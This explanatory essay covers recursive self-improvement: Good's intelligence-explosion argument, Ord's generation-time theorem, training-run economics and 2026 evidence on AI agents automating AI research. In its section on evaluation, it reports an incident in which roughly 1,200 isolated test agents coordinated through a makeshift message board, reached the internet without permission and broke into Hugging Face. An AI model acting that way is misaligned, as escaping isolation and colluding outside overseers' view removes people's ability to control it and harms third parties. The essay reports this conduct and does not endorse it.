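# AI that designs its successors, and the hardware each new generation needs

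## The idea of an AI that designs its successor

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the work of producing better AI systems, which then do that work better still. Each new system is the successor of the one before it, and each step is a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the early 1960s. By 2026 the leading AI companies were using the systems they sell for a growing share of their own programming and research, and were talking openly about going further. How fast this process could go depends partly on how good AI systems are at designing their successors. It also depends on the chips, electricity and money needed before each new system can run.

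### Models, training and compute

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called parameters. The computer sets these numbers itself by working through examples, a process called training.

A model that predicts the next word in a language of only three words, "the", "cat" and "sat", can be built from nine parameters. They form a grid with a row for each current word and a column for each possible next word. All nine start at 1, so each word has a one-in-three chance of following "the". Training adds 1 to the matching parameter each time one word follows another in a sample text. If "cat" follows "the" eight times in the sample and no other word does, the row for "the" becomes 1, 9, 1, and "cat" now has a nine-in-eleven chance, or 82 percent, of coming next.

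Using the finished model is called inference, and the model's numbers don't change during it. The computer looks up the row for "the", picks "cat", looks up the row for "cat", and continues one word at a time. Real language models work on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word, and have billions of parameters or more. To train them, instead of counting, the computer compares each prediction with the token that really came next, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

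A model does arithmetic for every token it processes. Compute is the capacity to do that arithmetic, counted in chips or in operations. Training compute is used to produce the finished model, and inference compute to run it afterwards. Researchers also use experimental compute for trial runs, which show whether an idea works before they commit to a full training run.

A crude way to improve the model is to let it look back at two words. That takes 27 parameters, because each of the nine possible pairs needs its own row of three, and looking back at three words takes 81. A bigger grid needs more memory, and more sample text and arithmetic to become accurate. A cleverer designer might start the 27 numbers from the values in the old, trained nine-number grid, so that the new model needs much less text to reach the same accuracy. Gains of this sort raise algorithmic efficiency, which is higher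 when a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### System 1 designs system 2

People made both improvements to the toy model, but in the loop an AI system makes the improvements. System 1 picks the changes, writes the training code, tests its ideas in small runs and then launches the full run that produces system 2. If system 2 is better at AI research, it designs system 3.

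An AI can design its successor without wanting to improve itself. In the directed form of the loop, which AI companies are working towards, people assign the task much as they would any other engineering task. They also supply and pay for the data centre, and decide whether the successor takes over.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly. He counts cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where they do none, and he includes both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. Editing and building have very different hardware needs, though. The older picture of self-improvement was a program that rewrites its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical design from 2003, is a pure example. It changes its code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement.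 A program like that could, in principle, go through many versions on the same computer.

There is much less to rewrite in a present-day model. Its abilities are mostly stored in its parameters, and nobody knows how to make a model broadly more capable by correcting billions of numbers like lines of code. An AI can easily edit the software around a model, such as its tools and standing instructions. But to get much better parameters, the designer, whether human or AI, has to train again. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, while the old system also needs chips to run on.

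### Good's argument

Good set out the reasoning in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fairly good description of what engineers eventually built.

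Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century.

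By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine designs better than people do. His argument depends on it also being able to design something better than itself, and he does not explain that step, though it is fairly easy to supply. If the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that human designers could manage, then a better designer with the same tools and budget should be able to design a better one. The same reasoning applies to each later machine.

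But this shows only that each successor beats its predecessor. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... also rises at every step but never passes 2. An explosion requires the steps to stay large and keep coming quickly. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption of "the same budget".

Good wrote more about money than about the intelligence explosion. He expected the price of the first machine to be "exceedingly high". His one worked figure is a hundred billion dollars, which at ten dollars per artificial neuron might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a human brain. He thought a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but that twice the money would fairly probably buy an ultraintelligent one. To estimate the machine's value, he borrowed a claim that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, made that sum a unit, and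 valued the machine at a million of them, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of one keynes in advance. That is 100 million pounds, or about 280 million dollars at the exchange rate of the day, so his hundred-billion-dollar figure was some 350 times the most he expected anyone to advance.

All of these sums are for the first machine, and Good gives no price for its successors. He comes closest when he replies to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He answers that such a machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment", but he does not say where the equipment would come from.

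In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good proposed educating a machine of Newton's calibre, teaching it how it was built, and asking it for "a far more economical and larger machine". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. "More economical" corresponds to better algorithmic efficiency, and "larger" means more hardware. Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably didn't. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would run into insurmountable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can when they grow too big.

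### What the conclusion still needs

The explosion requires the designers to get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Suppose system 1 needs twelve months to design system 2, each system works twice as fast as the one before, and each further improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. The successive steps then take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, so the loop speeds up. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work as the last, the steps take 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months, and the loop keeps slowing down even though each system is still twice as fast as the one before.

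Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identified the central issue in Good's thesis as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind one gets by spending the output of the present mind on making the next. History gives some reason to doubt that these returns will be high enough. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. AI research may differ because, when AI systems do the research, the researchers improve along with the product. Whether they improve fast enough is an empirical question. A rough calculation in the same paper, from September 2026, estimated that this feedback loop was too weak to accelerate without growing inputs, but was getting stronger.

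The conclusion also depends on having hardware for every successor. Without it, Good's machine could be a superb designer and still produce only designs. If each generation needed three times the compute of the last, the fifth successor would need 243 times as much as the original system, and the tenth about 59,000 times as much. A successor that improves only in efficiency avoids this growth, but it still has to be trained, and the experiments that led to its design also use chips. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments, inference and training among the inputs that could become bottlenecks in the loop, along with human labour and data.

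More hardware can also make up for the growing difficulty of each improvement for a while, so a company that doubles its chips every year may keep up a steady pace. This makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from better design. If the supply of chips then stops growing, further progress has to come from better design alone.

### Hawkins's objection

In June 2008, IEEE Spectrum published *The Singularity*, a special report on the technological singularity, which many writers define as the moment when machine progress runs away from human control. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer maker Palm and later Numenta, a company that models its technology on the human neocortex, told the magazine that he thought runaway growth would never happen. He argued that a computer able to design faster computers would speed things up for a time, but that there are limits to how large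 and fast a computer can be, so the world would end up in the same place, only a bit sooner. More generally, he said, exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, and there are always limits to that.

Hawkins is surely right that growth ends somewhere. Ord agrees, and doubts that anyone who models these explosions believes their curves go to infinity. He uses the standard equation for growth under a limit, in which ability A grows at the rate kA(1 − A/K), where k sets the speed and K is the ceiling. When A is 1 percent of K, growth is 99 percent as fast as it would be without a ceiling, and it is still half as fast when A reaches half of K. A ceiling many orders of magnitude above the starting point therefore slows early growth very little.

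Whether the loop would reach the limit only "a bit sooner" than human engineers depends on how far away the limit is. Suppose that human engineers double the ability of computers every two years and that the loop doubles it every three months. If the limit is eight times the present level, or three doublings away, people reach it in six years and the loop in nine months, which saves a few product cycles. If the limit is a million times the present level, or about twenty doublings away, people need about forty years and the loop about five. Both routes end in the same place, as Hawkins said, but people living through a millionfold increase in five years would still call it an explosion.

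Hawkins's point about resources is harder to answer than his point about final limits. The physical ceiling on computing may be very remote, but the number of chips in the world in any given year is a much closer limit. He added that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and only partly from brain size or algorithms. This applies to today's models, because even a cleverly designed successor has to be trained.

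### Where the loop stood in 2026

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, was published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It defines recursive self-improvement more strictly than Ord does, requiring that an AI system be able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Favaro and Clark write that "we are not there yet" and do not think it is inevitable. At the time, Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people still chose the goals, and Claude lagged well behind them in judging which problems were worth the effort.

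Favaro and Clark also consider a future in which progress stalls because chip factories, power grids or the links between machines cannot keep up. They think a stall is unlikely because every AI ability they can measure has kept improving so far. That trend is decent evidence about the models, but weak evidence about whether the factories can keep up.

If the loop does close, they expect people to move mostly into oversight and checking, and the pace of AI development to depend entirely on the availability of compute, or on how quickly the systems discover efficiencies in training and inference. This forecast comes from a company with a stake in the outcome, and nobody has a closed loop to test it on. It echoes both parts of Good's request for a larger and more economical machine. Compute and efficiency may not be separate limits. The loop could run fast on existing chips if AI systems can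 find efficiencies mainly by thinking, but if they have to run large experiments, the search for efficiencies also needs compute.

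## One trip around the loop and how long it takes

The pace of the loop depends on its generation time, the time from when one system starts research to when its successor does. Ord borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In this loop, a generation has seven steps. Most of them can take hours or days, but in 2026 the main training run still takes months.

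### The seven steps

System 1 first proposes a change, perhaps a new way to arrange the parameters or a different mix of training text, and writes the code to try it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best AI systems can complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

The next step is a small test. If the full training run will take 100 days, a test with a thousandth of its compute occupies the same chips for less than two and a half hours. The test can be informative because a model's performance often follows a predictable curve as training compute grows. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

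Some improvements give large gains only at scale, so system 1 then repeats the promising tests with more compute. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute. A test with a hundredth of the full run's compute takes one day on the same chips, and a hundred such tests take as long as the full run.

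Then system 1 launches the main training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. That assumes the data centre already exists. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to get it.

The main training run produces a model that is mostly good at continuing text. A further phase, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Eth and Davidson wrote in 2025 that this phase was far shorter than the main run but was becoming longer and more important.

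After that, people or other AI systems evaluate whether system 2 is better at research and safe to use. Evaluation can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident during a test of hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test systems before companies use them internally. That would add a step to every generation that moves at human speed.

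Finally, system 2 starts research. This step is nearly instant because the company only has to load the new model onto chips it already has. Getting better chips takes years of manufacturing and construction.

The steps can overlap, since a company can keep looking for improvements while the next model trains. It could even start a new three-month training run every month, each on a third of its chips, and so finish a new model every month. But each model's designer would still be a system that was already at work three months earlier, so overlap would not shorten the time between a designer and the system it designed.

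### How long a training run should last

Training, the longest step, has been getting longer. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025), Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Training runs should eventually stop getting longer, because a long run competes with runs that start later, on better hardware and with better algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) put the economic limit at 14 to 15 months. Emberson and Edelman, using newer estimates of the speed of progress, put it at 8.6 months, with a 90 percent range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. They expected the largest runs to reach 8.6 months around May 2027.

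A simplified calculation gives the same 8.6 months. Emberson and Edelman assume that every year algorithmic efficiency triples and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing, so waiting a year to start multiplies the value of each day of training by 4.05. A run of *d* years that must finish on a fixed date has to start *d* years earlier, using the methods and chips available then. Its output is therefore proportional to *d* / 4.05^*d*, which is largest when *d* = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.715 years.

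A developer in a hurry loses fairly little by choosing a shorter run. A three-month run that finishes on the same day as the ideal run achieves two-thirds as much. The ideal length also falls when methods improve faster. If algorithmic efficiency doubled ten times as often, the same formula would give an ideal run of just over one month. Eth and Davidson reach a similar conclusion without the formula, arguing that once progress is very fast, a model that takes months to train is out of date when it arrives, so developers would probably choose much shorter runs.

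### What release dates reveal

Release dates are a poor measure of generation time, though they are the easiest evidence for outsiders to get. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the gap between a developer's frontier models at one to two years, but new models were already appearing more often than that. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark scores, the record among reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering) was broken in September 2024, December 2024, March 2025 and April 2025, at gaps of 96, 104 and 16 days. OpenAI held the record in December and again in April, four months apart. The company published an account of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and a safety report on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

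Two months is shorter than one large training run, so these releases can't each come from a full trip around the loop that began after the previous trip ended. Companies can overlap their training runs and can release several models from one main run by further refining the model it produces.

Companies also use new systems internally before releasing them to the public. When Epoch AI matches a developer's research spending to its models, it assumes the developer spent the money about three months before the release. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

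### Solomonoff's shrinking loops

If each trip takes months, can AI ability still grow without limit by a particular date? In mathematics, a curve that passes every finite level before a fixed date has a singularity at that date. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described the simplest way to produce one.

In Ord's version of the example, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, then a quarter. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), by which time the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

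Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumes a slower start, with the cost of computing halving every four years at first, then every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In its equations, money buys machines that do research, and research makes the next machines cheaper. Any steady rate of spending, however small, leads to a singularity in this model, but the date depends on the budget.

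Solomonoff's unit of spending is the yearly amount that, at starting prices, would buy machines equal to the whole human computer science community. At that rate the singularity comes after about four and a half years. At a tenth of it the wait is about 11 years, and at a hundredth it is more than 21. A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long because the machines keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Solomonoff thought the infinity at the singularity showed where the equations would stop working and didn't take it literally, though he did expect growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

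The roboticist Hans Moravec then looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that computers produce knowledge and that knowledge makes computers faster. Growth is exponential when speed rises in proportion to knowledge, and reaches a singularity when speed rises with the square of knowledge. Moravec was surprised to find the threshold between these two cases, where he had expected no singularity.

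Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed down which growth rates produce a singularity. A quantity *x* that grows at the rate *x*^1.1 reaches a singularity at time 10, and one that grows at the rate *x*^1.01 reaches one at time 100. The singularity disappears only when the exponent falls to exactly 1. Growth at the rate *x*(1 + log *x*) is far faster than exponential but has no singularity, while squaring the logarithm produces one. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell such cases apart.

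### Ord's theorem

Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations are continuous, so each improvement immediately starts to help with the next. Ord's model has separate steps, where *A*ₙ is the AI system's ability after *n* trips around the loop and *T*ₙ is the time the *n*th trip takes.

Suppose that every trip takes six months and adds the square of the present ability. Starting from 2, ability goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after six trips it is about 10²⁶. Ability is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of trips fit before it. A fixed generation time therefore rules out a singularity, however much each trip adds. The same holds if trips get shorter but never drop below some minimum length.

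The continuous version of this example reaches infinity after three months, when system 1 is only halfway through making its first successor. This happens only because the equation lets system 1 benefit from improvements that nobody has yet built into a model.

For infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time, each trip's length has to shrink quickly enough that the sum is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Trips of 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, each 20 percent shorter than the last, meet the condition because they add up to 30 months. If the *n*th trip instead takes 6/*n* months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the sum grows without limit, so 226 trips fit into three years and about 91,000 into six, but infinitely many never fit into a finite time.

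The other requirement is that ability grows without bound as the trips continue, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. His theorem combines the two:

*Ability has a singularity if and only if the sum of the times T*ₙ *is finite and the sum of the gains A*ₙ₊₁ − *A*ₙ *is infinite.*

If the times taken by successive trips around the loop add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount of ability, so ability is finite on every date. If the gains add up to a finite number, ability stays below a ceiling however many trips there are. If the times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many trips finish before the date given by the sum of the times, and ability passes every level before that date.

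Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord describes a loop whose *n*th trip takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A*. Its gains are enormous, but it doesn't produce a singularity. A loop whose *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/*n* to ability does produce one, even though its gains are tiny and shrinking.

No real system will go through infinitely many generations, so the theorem has limited direct use. Ord concedes that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without strong assumptions. The theorem is more useful as a warning about models that leave out generation time. It also offers little reassurance about safety, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

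### What happens when the loop can't get any shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can improve the software around itself in seconds, but designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The short loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

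If every trip around the loop takes six months, six generations fit into three years. If instead the first trip takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, with a minimum of one month, the first nine trips take about 26 months in total. The tenth would take 0.8 of a month without the minimum, so it and every later trip take one month. Ten of these fit into the remaining ten months, for a total of 19 generations. If every successor is twice as able as its designer, six generations multiply ability by 64 and 19 multiply it by about 520,000.

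If each generation takes at least three months, roughly the length of a frontier training run, only ten generations fit, and ability rises about a thousandfold. Without a minimum, the generation times would meet the Zeno condition, and modeled ability would become infinite at month 30.

Ord describes the growth he finds plausible in four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- **Phase 0:** people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
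- **Phase 1:** AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** the generation time reaches its minimum, and growth settles into a new, much steeper exponential.
- **Phase 3:** ability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

In the 19-generation example, phase 1 covers the first 26 months and phase 2 the last ten. The example assumes that each trip multiplies ability by a fixed factor. If each trip added a fixed amount instead, ability would grow in a straight line during phase 2. If a government or company required tests before each new system could start research, those tests would also limit how short the loop could get, so people could partly choose its minimum length.

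### The cost of training from scratch

The main training run could set the minimum time for one trip around the loop, because developers usually train a new frontier model from scratch. Eth and Davidson asked how much delay these training runs would cause if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of hardware.

If each training run takes a fraction *k* of the time of the one before, all the runs together take no longer than the length of the first run divided by 1 − *k*. With a first run of two months, that limit is 20 months when *k* is 0.9 and eight months when *k* is 0.75. Better algorithms make the shorter runs possible. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the developer can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. Whether the remaining gain is enough to keep the loop speeding up depends on the returns to research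 effort.

Tom Davidson estimated how much longer acceleration takes if some gains in software efficiency go toward shorter training, in the Forethought note, which he labels as rough. He assumes that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time takes one more doubling, used for speed instead of ability, so the whole loop needs six doublings to run twice as fast, and acceleration takes only about 20 percent longer. In an aggressive scenario where one doubling would have been enough, the loop needs two, and acceleration takes twice as long.

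Six doublings is a 64-fold gain in efficiency, though. On the same terms, shortening a 100-day run to 30 days takes between ten and eleven doublings, a gain of about 1,400 times. This is twice the gain that Cunningham and colleagues measured over seven years for GPT-2's level of ability. A developer could shorten the run sooner by using more of the gains for speed, but the model would be less capable than it would otherwise be.

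Davidson's spreadsheet model gives a longer delay. It starts on the day AI systems take over all of the research, with algorithms improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. It then calculates the number of months until modelled ability becomes infinite.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
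| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With a 100-day first run, retraining makes the process take about three times as long. The 20 percent estimate assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter as automation gradually speeds up research, while the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives when runs are still long. The delay therefore depends heavily on how suddenly AI takes over the research.

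The spreadsheet gives half of the compute to research and half to training a single model continuously, with new training adding to the old, so it does not model training from scratch, despite the note's title. It also sets no minimum length for a training run, whereas in Ord's model that minimum finally stops the acceleration. Both simplifications probably make the loop look faster than it would be, while leaving out improvements made after training probably makes it look slower. Davidson concludes that a complete run-up to infinity in under ten months is unlikely, unless training runs are already much shorter when it starts or the improvements made after training turn out to be large.

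### Improving one model again and again

The obvious way to avoid the wait is to keep the trained model and improve it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied techniques for doing this with the models of the time. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute a model would have needed to do equally well without it. If a model with a calculator does as well as a model without one that had five times the training compute, the calculator has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

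"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer's extra training cost about 0.1 percent as much as its original training run.

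Across all the techniques, the extra training usually used less than 1 percent of the compute of the main training run. If the main run took 100 days, 1 percent would take one day on the same chips. A loop that only refined an existing model might therefore run a hundred times while a rival waited for one new model.

But the gains were often narrow. Training GPT-3 on human instructions and preferences was worth more than 3,900 times the training compute at following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Some techniques also saved training compute by using more compute for each answer. One had a second model pick the best of 100 attempted solutions. This was worth more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics test, but each answer took 200 times as much compute. A team of AI researchers running on a fixed number of chips would have to shrink to a two-hundredth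 of its size to work that way all the time.

The figures are rough, since Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments and could not say how large the techniques' combined effect would be. Many of the techniques worked only on sufficiently large models. Post-training has grown a lot since 2023, so the costs are probably out of date. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still listed repeated refinement as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but said it was unclear how far it could go.

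In the terms of Ord's theorem, refinement does well on time, but its gains may be bounded. If successive rounds on one model give gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, their total never passes 20, however quickly they come. That might still be enough to transform the research for a year or two. After that, the developer has to start another main training run, and each trip around the loop takes months again.

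## What AI systems can already do in designing AI

An AI system can't design its successor until it can write code, run experiments and choose what to work on, as people at AI companies do now. AI agents are models that run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next until they finish a task. By late 2026, they were excellent at many kinds of coding, uneven at running experiments and still worse than people at choosing what to work on.

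Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell these agents. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that existing evidence was too limited to measure or forecast the automation of AI research and depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much more since then, but outsiders still can't check most of it.

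### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality. Many of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

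In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But without Claude, the company would probably have left many of those errors unfixed, so the fixes didn't save it four years of research.

Anthropic also repeats one fixed test with every model it releases, which makes the models easier to compare. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

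The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code for the largest training runs, which leaves much less to improve, so Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times as fast.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, worked on code of that kind. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by about 1 percent, so the operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the run. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. Newer models could probably find more, but the difference between 52 times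 and 1 percent comes mostly from comparing neglected code with carefully tuned code.

Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code, and an agent makes that half ten times as fast. The week's work now takes 55 percent as long, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because human review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

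### Running experiments

Running an experiment means deciding what to try, building it, launching it, watching for failures and interpreting the result. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents could do all of this on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor for performance is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent.

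The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per hour. Two people working normal hours would put in about 80 hours in a week, roughly a tenth of the agents' total.

People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. That is a serious weakness in work meant to improve such models. Because the agents made so many attempts to raise a single score, they may partly have found methods that suited the small test models and little else.

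Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, a March 2026 test that is closer to a step of the loop. Each agent had ten hours and one chip to post-train a small model to score better on a given benchmark, with no instructions about how to do it. The best agent averaged about 23 percent, against 51 percent for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. A frontier agent in early 2026 could not match the developers' post-training in ten hours on one chip. The developers had no ten-hour limit, so the test doesn't show that the agent was a worse researcher hour for hour.

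In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Success depended heavily on the kind of task. The figures below come from two 2026 news reports on the same research, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*.

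| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Two of the low scores are for launching the main training run and writing the code that lets system 2 run efficiently, both of which are needed every time the loop repeats. The 25 percent result also illustrates that "coding" covers very different jobs. An agent that can make a small program 52 times as fast may still fail when changing a large system with many parts, where no single number measures success.

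A 46 percent success rate is impressive for one task, but research projects require many tasks in a row. An agent with a 46 percent chance of completing each task would complete five in a row about 2 percent of the time. At 79 percent per task, it would do so about 31 percent of the time. A person who steps in after each failure can rescue most of these projects, as people do at OpenAI. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

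OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain part of the rise since March. This could bias the results in either direction, since researchers may choose easier tasks as they learn what agents do well, or harder ones as they come to trust them.

These success rates look low next to the best-known benchmark, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Anthropic reports that this length rose for Claude models from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. Yet OpenAI's agents completed barely a third of real four-to-eight-hour assignments unaided. Much of the difference probably arises because benchmark tasks need clear instructions and a way to check the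 answer, which everyday research often lacks.

Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rates. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Spending is a poor measure of research output, and the number of experiments is a slightly better one. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. But OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown significantly, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

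### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company rates each kind of research task on a scale from Epoch AI, from level 0, where AI is not involved, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, and at level 4 it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026).

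In August, Claude worked at level 4 on 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1 percent in March, according to *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The index records who steers each task, so the jump from 1 to 26 percent is good evidence that people have moved from directing individual steps to supervising whole tasks. It does not mean that research went 26 times as fast, or even twice as fast. If many tasks were just below the threshold between level 3 and level 4 in March, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all above it. The index also can't show whether the tasks were the right ones to do.

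### Choosing what to work on

One Anthropic test bears on this kind of judgement. Its researchers took real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a colleague was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments where the person took a detour that sent the session off course. They showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the person's choice was better.

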